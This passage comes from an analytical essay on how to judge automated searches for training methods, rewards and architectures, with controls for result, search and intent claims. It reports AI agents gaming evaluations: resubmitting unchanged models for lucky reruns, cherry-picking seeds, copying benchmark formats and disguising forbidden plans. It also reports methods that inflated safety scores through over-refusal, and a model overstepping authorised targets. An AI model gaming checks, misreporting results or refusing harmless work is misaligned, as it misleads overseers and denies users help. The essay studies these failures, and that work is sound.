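In a fairer comparison, the researchers started 30 new searches from the human ideas and let the agents in 30 others choose their own direction. Both groups did about equally well, so the agents' advantage seems to come mostly from repeated testing and revision rather than better initial ideas. However, agents given a human idea were free to abandon it. In a related test on jailbreaks, after about 20 methods, the work of teams that started from five different ideas was no more varied than that of the other teams.

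These experiments compare starting points and leave the search claim largely untested. The obvious baseline would be to ask the same model for 150 methods without showing it any results. The closest experiment, on sycophancy, stopped the agents from reading one another's results, which lowered the best score from 23.3% to 17.1%. But each agent could still learn from its own attempts, and repeated runs under the same conditions differed by more than that 6.2-point drop. Limiting the search space to ordinary supervised training, with any data the agents liked, had a larger effect, reducing the best score from 26.4% to 4.5%.

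### Reruns for luck

A monitoring program checked the agents' work on all 1,601 methods, and Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of them. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model for another chance at a high score. One agent described this deliberate use of best-of-N inflation as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten cases, agents imitated a benchmark's format in their training data, and in eight they disguised a forbidden plan (some cases fit more than one category). Only one of the 39, a lucky rerun of a method that already worked, reached the top three of its search, and none became a reported winner.

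The true number may be higher, because the count includes only what the monitor found. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* examines the logs of three such projects at Arcadia Impact. It describes a researcher who knew the task well but missed that an agent had spent some of its time gaming the metric.

### When a lower deception score means less deception

A lower deception score is harder to interpret than higher accuracy in image classification. MASK, the source of all the deception benchmarks used in the search, counts a lie when a model under pressure contradicts what it says in a neutral setting. A model could therefore lower its score by becoming vague in neutral settings, so that it has no stated belief to contradict. The researcher who proposed the best human idea foresaw this and included checks against it.

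Chen and colleagues tested how easily a search overfits its benchmark. When agents searched on a single prompt-injection benchmark (prompt injection hides instructions in the material a model reads), their best method closed 70.9% of the gap. The same method closed only 2.0% of the gap on one related benchmark and widened it by 11.9% on another. For jailbreaks, three teams each searched on a different benchmark. All three improved their scores, but on benchmarks they had not used, their winning methods did no better on average than the untrained model. Many methods also raised their scores by making the model refuse more. In the worst case, the model answered only 6% of harmless requests, below the required minimum of 58%.

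The main searches used several benchmarks to prevent this. Chen and colleagues tested how well that worked by auditing methods from different parts of the ranking for two failures. A lower score means a safer method.

| Method's rank in the search | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the median | 5.4 | 2.5 |
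| Reported winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The winner for prompt injection moved the audit score 86% of the way from the untrained model's level to the safest possible rating. The winner for deception moved it only 28% of the way, although it had closed over 80% of the gap on the benchmarks. The two scales are not equivalent, because Petri scores a whole conversation by its worst moment. But we would also expect this difference if part of the benchmark gain came from fitting the test. The winning method trained the model on direct questions and on text to continue, and MASK scores both kinds of prompt.

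The winning method scored higher than the median method on the benchmarks but behaved only about as well in the audit. Four methods for each of two failures are too few to settle whether this pattern holds. Chen and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks, or such small models, may have reached a limit. In another experiment on sycophancy, a search restricted to unusual methods found one that scored higher on the benchmark than the ordinary search's winner but did worse in the audit.

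An audit stops being an independent test once a search optimises for it. Chen and colleagues ran such a search on a 32-billion-parameter model, with twelve agents working for a week on ten kinds of failure at once. The best permitted method scored 21.6. The highest-scoring method reached 48.0, but it failed the researchers' checks because the model refused more harmless requests. Of 73 rejections, 69 involved this problem. If the researchers had not measured refusals, the search would have returned a model that appeared to have improved more than twice as much but was less useful.

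Claude Sonnet 5 ran a similar search on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best result scored 65% on the audit, compared with 72% for the released model. This comparison favours the search, because it directly optimised its score on that audit. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether any of the improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks.

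Petri also has a weakness as a final judge, because a Claude model both conducts the conversations and rates them. If that model shares blind spots with the Claude agents that designed the methods, the audit will miss the same problems those agents missed, much as reward models with different seeds can share errors. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found significant shortcomings, so adding more benchmarks would only partly fix this problem.

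Two tests of similar behaviour in a commercial model gave very different results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra never went beyond its authorised target in a new test, whereas an earlier model had done so 48% of the time. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* quotes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Astra took malicious actions up to 12% of the time when it was unclear whether internet access was allowed. Both results can be correct because the situations differed, but the first evidently does not describe Astra's behaviour in general.

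### Judging research without an agreed score

All these searches depended on failures that someone already knew how to measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much alignment research is hard to supervise, so automated work could look convincing while containing serious errors that neither people nor agents notice. This could happen even if the agents were not trying to deceive anyone.

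To discover alignment methods automatically, a model might have to judge which ideas are worth pursuing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests this ability with 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety experiments. Experienced researchers rated the proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their ratings, and the benchmark kept only judgements they felt strongly about. Baig and colleagues estimate that an experienced researcher would agree with these preferences 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time.

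With 92 pairs, a model that guesses will usually score between 40% and 60%. Even the best result is therefore barely distinguishable from chance, and choosing the highest of several scores makes a lucky one more likely. Narrowing the range to between 45% and 55% would take about four times as many pairs. A search that used such a judge as its outer metric would select mostly for the judge's errors.

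The human preferences are also an imperfect standard, because they record which proposal researchers liked, and nobody ran the experiments to find out which was more useful. A reader of the forum version of *TASTE* objected that the judges had too few resources to form a considered opinion. Because the benchmark left out pairs that researchers felt less sure about, agreement on ordinary proposals is probably below 77%.

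## What the cases share and the controls they call for

Nearly every search described so far found something that works, but the studies differ in how well they show that the search was responsible for the result. The table compares eight cases. "Own team" means that the main evidence comes from the researchers who ran the search.

| Case | What it searched | Baseline | Equal budget | Complete searches | Fresh-seed retest | Held-out test | Who checked |
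|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARTS | Architectures | Best of 8 or 24 random ones | In GPU time, with few candidates | 4, best reported | Yes, for images | Yes | Li and Talwalkar, Yang and colleagues |
| ShinkaEvolve on nine mathematical problems | Programs | Two kinds of sampling | Yes, $20 each | 1 per problem | Not needed, scores are exact | Not needed | Gideoni and colleagues |
| Eureka | Rewards | Human rewards; 32 independent rewards | Only with sampling, at 32 of 80 rewards | 5, best reported | Yes | No | Cardenoso and Caarls, with a small model |
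| Gran Turismo | Rewards | GT Sophy's reward | Human effort uncounted | 10, all counted | Yes | No | Own team |
| ARBO | Rewards | Five rival searches | Yes, 128 rewards each | 1 reported | Not for main scores | No | Own team |
| DiscoRL | Update rules | Hand-designed algorithms | Human effort uncounted | 1 per rule | Yes | Yes, unseen environments | Luo and Gaspard, mostly on small tasks |
| DiscoPOP | Losses | Two DPO models | No, about 100 tries against 2 | 1 | No | Yes, but it influenced the choice | Own team |
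| Anthropic's safety agents | Training methods | 4 or 5 human ideas per failure | No, about 150 tries | 1 per failure in the main result | On larger models | Yes, plus an audit | Own team |

These studies generally test the winning candidate more thoroughly than the search that found it. None of them combines an equal-budget random baseline with several complete searches that all count towards the result. Real and colleagues did both for architectures in 2018, so it can be done, although it took them about 47,000 GPU-days. The comparisons with human designs were the weakest part of these studies, because people either got far fewer attempts than the search or nobody counted their attempts.

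### Where the comparison with NAS breaks down

NAS had an agreed score, so its controls cover only result claims and search claims. A reward search can rank every candidate correctly by task score and still return a reward that trains unwanted behaviour, so intent claims need separate controls.

The search spaces also differ. Nearly all random architectures in the DARTS search space were about equally accurate, so no search could have improved much on a random draw. Reward functions vary far more, and eight from a single round had success rates from 0% to 89%. A search can therefore do much better than the average reward function, so random sampling is easy to beat here, though it was hard to beat in NAS.

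Random search remains demanding. Suppose a share p of the rewards that a language model writes are good enough for the task. The chance that N independent attempts include at least one of them is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If one reward in 20 is good enough, 80 attempts have a 98% chance of including one, so feedback between rounds can add little. If only one in 1,000 is good enough, the chance is 8%, and a strategy that learns from its failures could make a large difference. Researchers can estimate this fraction from the first round of a search, before any feedback, if they publish the scores of every candidate, not just the winner.

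A discovered reward could also beat a human one because its scale suits the learning algorithm, without describing the task any better. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the best behaviour unchanged, but it can determine whether an algorithm learns at all. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) found that DDPG, a standard algorithm for continuous control, failed to learn a simulated running task when they scaled its rewards by a factor below 0.01. Testing the human reward at several scales would rule out this explanation.

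### Controls for a result claim

A search's winner needs to be retrained or retested on fresh seeds, because picking the best of N results inflates its score. This inflation affected the winning agent designs on the AIME. For a final score on tests like this, Gideoni and colleagues recommend using at least 300 answers, or ten passes through a 30-question competition, and reporting a 95% confidence interval.

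Search, selection and final testing also need separate data. DiscoPOP's held-out tests were no longer held out once they influenced which loss the researchers highlighted. The problem is worse when agents run the search, because they can query a scorer hundreds of times. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine Claude agents look for ways to train a strong language model using only a weaker model's labels. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than the weaker one, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct labels. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after 800 hours of combined work.

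The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, and they exploited this by cherry-picking random seeds. Limits on submissions prevented this only when very strict, at around ten submissions in hundreds of hours. Data that the search had not used provides better evidence. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and programming problems, while another worked on mathematics but failed on programming. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, it improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect they applied it badly, but a gain in one setting doesn't guarantee a gain in another.

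A claim about a search's result needs tests with other learning algorithms and in other environments, unless it is explicitly limited to one algorithm and one environment. In NAS, CNAS did well on CIFAR-10 but did worse than random sampling on four other datasets. Booth and colleagues found that the best reward can depend on the learning algorithm.

Someone also needs to inspect how the winning method gets its score. Wen and colleagues' agents found that the most frequent answer to a mathematics problem was often correct. On the programming problems, they worked out which solutions came from the same language model and which of these groups tended to be right. Neither trick involves learning from a weak teacher, so the researchers did not use these two datasets for the search.

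The rival design, even if a person made it, should have the same compute, tuning and prompts as the search result. RLDiscover's median gain on nine tasks fell from 20.1% to 2.6% when the search started from stronger programs. Henderson and colleagues ran three public implementations of TRPO, a hand-designed algorithm, on the same running task with nearly identical settings and got average scores of 1,939, 834 and 205. Researchers should therefore check that their copy of a baseline reaches its published score before claiming to beat it.

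Human-designed rewards need the same care when they serve as baselines. Ma and colleagues cite a survey in which 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners said they design rewards by trial and error, and 89% considered their own rewards sub-optimal. Beating such a reward is useful in practice, but it is weak evidence about what people could achieve if they had as many attempts as the search.

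A placebo reward is essential when training starts from a capable model, since Qwen2.5-Math-7B made large gains even when coin flips decided its rewards. The placebo matters less for a robot that starts with no skills, but the test takes only a few training runs.

### Controls for a search claim

A claim about a search method needs a random baseline with the same budget as the search. ENAS was compared with single random architectures, which did not meet that standard. If a language model proposes the candidates, the baseline is independent sampling from that model with the same prompt. Goldie and colleagues report that even comparisons between different methods for discovering reinforcement learning algorithms are severely lacking.

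A study needs to run several complete searches because the best one can be far from typical. The best of ten Eureka searches by Cardenoso and Caarls beat the original reward on four of five tasks, but the average search did worse than the original reward on all five. A study should report every search, or at least the average and the spread.

Ablations are most informative when they change one part at a time. Yu and colleagues did this when they gave ENAS accurate scores but kept its strategy, whereas Eureka's ablation removed both the best previous reward and its training statistics.

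Ablations can also reveal a human contribution. Teams of agents in the weak-to-strong study improved faster and reached higher scores when each agent started with a different research direction. Without assigned directions, they soon converged on a few ideas. Chen and colleagues found no benefit from starting their agents with a human idea, but they gave each run only one. The variety of the starting points may therefore matter more than their quality.

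### Controls for an intent claim

An agent can score highly while completely failing to do what people wanted. Henderson and colleagues describe a simulated swimming robot that can earn a return of about 130 by curling up and flailing. PPO averaged 107 on this task and TRPO 214, so a learning curve that climbs to 130 looks like progress even if the robot never swims. The researchers noticed the problem by watching videos of the trained robots.

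An intent claim needs this kind of evidence from outside the outer metric. People can compare recordings without knowing which reward produced them, as they did for Eureka's running humanoid. Instruments can measure what observers miss, such as the 3,000 newtons of force a robot put on a patient's arm. Researchers can also create situations where the metric and the intention conflict. Chen and colleagues searched over ten failures at once, and would have gotten a much less useful model if they had not counted refusals of harmless requests.

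It is best to choose these checks before the search begins and keep the search from using their results. Otherwise the checks become part of the outer metric. Passing them makes an intent claim more credible but can't prove it, because people can check only for the failures they think of.

### How many runs are enough

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the basic rule: "A single lucky seed is not evidence." Five seeds may not be enough either. Henderson and colleagues trained TRPO ten times on the running task, changing only the seed, and split the runs into two groups of five. The average learning curves looked as if they came from two different algorithms, and a t-test averaged over the course of training gave p = 0.0016. Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, so a striking split is easier to find than this p-value suggests. But a typical study has only one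 group of five for each method, so its readers can't tell whether that group was lucky. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), all the papers that Henderson's team reviewed, including their own, used five seeds or fewer.

An interval shows how uncertain a result is. On a simulated walking task, one algorithm scored 44% higher than another, but the 95% interval for the difference ran from −81% to +112%.

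*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) recommends calculating confidence intervals with a stratified bootstrap. For a study with ten runs on each of 26 games, the program draws ten runs at random for each game, allowing repeats, and calculates the overall score. It does this thousands of times and reports the range containing the middle 95% of the scores. The method works well with as few as ten runs per game, but with three the interval is too narrow.

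Agarwal's team also trained five algorithms 100 times on each of 26 Atari games to see how much a small sample can mislead. They needed 50 to 100 runs to compare median scores reliably. The interquartile mean needs far fewer. It drops the lowest and highest quarters of the runs and averages the rest, so one extraordinary game cannot dominate it. CURL, an algorithm that had appeared to beat the older DER, did far worse than DER when the team scored both by their maximum evaluation score. CURL's designers had reported that maximum instead of the score at the end of training.

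The probability of improvement, which Gideoni and colleagues used to compare agent designs, comes from the same paper. On the ProcGen games, several published improvements had a probability of improvement of only 50% to 70%, and one had a probability between 40% and 50%. The measure ignores the size of the improvement, so it should accompany an average.

Before an experiment, researchers can estimate how many runs they need. Let s be the standard deviation between runs, d the smallest difference worth detecting and n the number of runs per method. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is s × √(2/n). To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, d must be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the significance level plus 0.84 for the 80%). Solving d = 2.8 × s × √(2/n) for n gives

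n ≈ 16 × (s/d)²

Detecting a difference as large as the noise takes about 16 runs per method, and detecting a difference half as large takes 64. The formula gives slightly too few runs when samples are small. For a difference twice as large as the noise, it gives four runs, but the exact answer is six.

DiscoPOP led the retrained DPO model on MT-Bench by 0.028 points, with noise of roughly 0.055, so confirming the lead would take about 62 training runs for each loss. Those 124 runs would take longer than the search, which trained about 100 models. Many searches can find differences that are too small to verify within their own budgets.

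For a search claim, n counts complete searches, and extra training seeds are no substitute. If a study runs k searches and retrains each winner on m seeds, the standard error of the method's average is

√(search variance / k + seed variance / (k × m))

Suppose both standard deviations are 10 points. One search with 100 retraining seeds has a standard error of about 10 points, while five searches with four seeds each have a standard error of 5. The five searches also show how much outcomes vary from one search to the next, which a single search can't show.

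### Experts and models with the same compute

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark of AI research skill from October 2026, is the fairest recent comparison between people and automated researchers. It gave 24 human experts and 20 language models the same eight open-ended tasks, such as choosing training data or making a model resist adversarial prompts. Each participant could use one graphics processor for 40 hours. The participants designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while the same coding agent wrote and ran the programs for all of them. This separates the ability to choose good experiments from the ability to program.

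The main measure is the compute multiplier. If an expert reaches a score after 40 GPU-hours and a model reaches it after 20, the model's multiplier is 40/20 = 2. Because runs seldom end with the same score, Jaffe and Sherburn compare them at the weaker run's final score. The multiplier is very similar to the "multiple of random search" that Li and Talwalkar proposed for NAS, with an expert in place of random search.

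Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.30, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The study has several of the controls that the reward searches lack. Each model had six runs per task, participants saw only validation scores, and a separate test set determined the results. An auditing agent checked every submission for cheating, and the researchers confirmed its findings by hand. The baseline also favoured people, because it was the best of at least two expert attempts per task, while the model's result was an average over all its runs.

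The budgets were equal in experimental compute but not in other ways. Models could generate unlimited text within the time limit. An Opus 5.5 run cost $282 on average and an expert's run $9,123, including salary, so the money for one expert run would have covered about 32 model runs. The measured rate of progress also depends on the metric. The compute multiplier of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but the quality of their final results, relative to the experts', has doubled only about every 14.6 months since 2023.

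All eight tasks had a clear, quick score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four of them, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop, but it suggests models may do worse when they have to work out what counts as success, as they would when discovering a reward for a vague goal.

The transcripts also show that Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a new seed. The strongest human participants measured the variation between identical runs in their first experiment and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. An agent that rarely repeats experiments will tend to build on lucky results, so the people who set up a search should require repeated runs.

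### An audit of an invented claim

Suppose a team announces that its language model has discovered a better reward for training a robot hand to open a valve. The hand succeeds 82% of the time when trained with this reward, compared with 60% for an expert's reward, and the team says the new reward better captures careful handling. The search tested 80 rewards with one training run each. Each run takes two GPU-hours at $2.50 per hour, so a run costs $5 and the search cost $400. Success rates vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points.

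| Check | Training runs | Cost | Claim tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner and expert reward, 16 fresh seeds each | 32 | $160 | Result |
| Random reward and success-only reward, 5 seeds each | 10 | $50 | Result |
| Expert reward tuned in 80 attempts, then 16 fresh seeds | 96 | $480 | Result |
| Winner and tuned expert reward with another learning algorithm, 16 seeds each | 32 | $160 | Result |
| 5 new searches and 5 rounds of independent sampling, 80 rewards each, 4 fresh seeds per winner | 840 | $4,200 | Search |
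| Force sensors and 20 paid raters | 0 | $400 | Intent |

On fresh seeds, the robot succeeds 71% of the time when trained with the winning reward and 60% with the expert reward. This 11-point lead is half the announced one, but it is real, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 18 points. The random reward and the success-only reward both lead to success rates near zero, so the robot clearly learns something from the discovered reward.

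Next, the auditors try 80 versions of the expert reward with different weights and scales. The best one reaches 68% on fresh seeds. The discovered reward is now ahead by 3 points, with an interval from −4 to 10. It beats the expert's original reward, but there is no good evidence that it beats an equally tuned version. With the other learning algorithm, the two rewards do equally well.

The search claim is the most expensive to check. Winners from the five new searches average 69%, and winners from independent sampling average 66%. If the true quality of winners has a standard deviation of 4 points between searches, each winner's four-seed average has a standard deviation of √(4² + 10²/4), or 6.4 points. The interval for the 3-point lead then runs from about −6 to 12 points. Settling the question would take about 73 searches per method and cost over $61,000, which doesn't seem worthwhile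 for a 3-point difference.

Finally, the sensors show that the robots trained with the discovered reward often strike the valve, and most raters prefer the robots trained with the expert's reward. The intent claim therefore fails, even though the success rate is real. The team can still say that its search quickly found a reward about as good as a well-tuned expert one at getting the valve open. The checks behind these two conclusions cost $1,250, about three times as much as the original search. The first retest alone, which cost $160, removed half of the lead.

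### Searches too large to repeat

Researchers often object that such controls take too much computation. Discovering Disco103, for example, took the equivalent of 14 years on one processor core. Agarwal and colleagues note that even without a search, running one algorithm five times on more than 50 Atari games takes over 1,000 GPU-days. They doubt that faster computers will solve the problem, since researchers tend to move on to more demanding benchmarks.

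A team that can't repeat the full search can repeat a smaller version. Five searches and five random baselines with 50 candidates each take half as much compute as one search with 1,000 candidates. But rankings may change with the budget, as they did for local search in the DARTS space. Testing two or three sizes shows whether the lead over random search is growing or shrinking, although the trend may not continue.

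Publishing more of what the search produced also helps, as independent tests of Disco103's released weights showed. If a team releases every candidate with its score, others can estimate how much picking the best of N candidates inflated the reported result, and calculate how often a smaller random search would have done as well. Gideoni and colleagues also ask researchers to disclose the hints and starting programs behind a discovery, because these may have contributed more than the search strategy.

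The cost argument is weaker for searches run by language-model agents. The weak-to-strong search cost about $18,000 in total. An agent in the study by Chen and colleagues costs about $4 an hour in model fees, compared with the $150 an hour they paid human researchers. A full 48-hour search with five agents costs about $960 in fees, plus about 75 hours of training on one graphics processor and the benchmark tests. A company that trains frontier models could repeat the search several times, with and without feedback between attempts, at minor expense.

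When researchers cannot repeat a search, they can make a narrower claim, such as "This update rule trains good agents on these unseen games." Supporting that claim requires new agents and fair baselines, but not a second search. They would need several searches to support the broader claim that "our method discovers good update rules."
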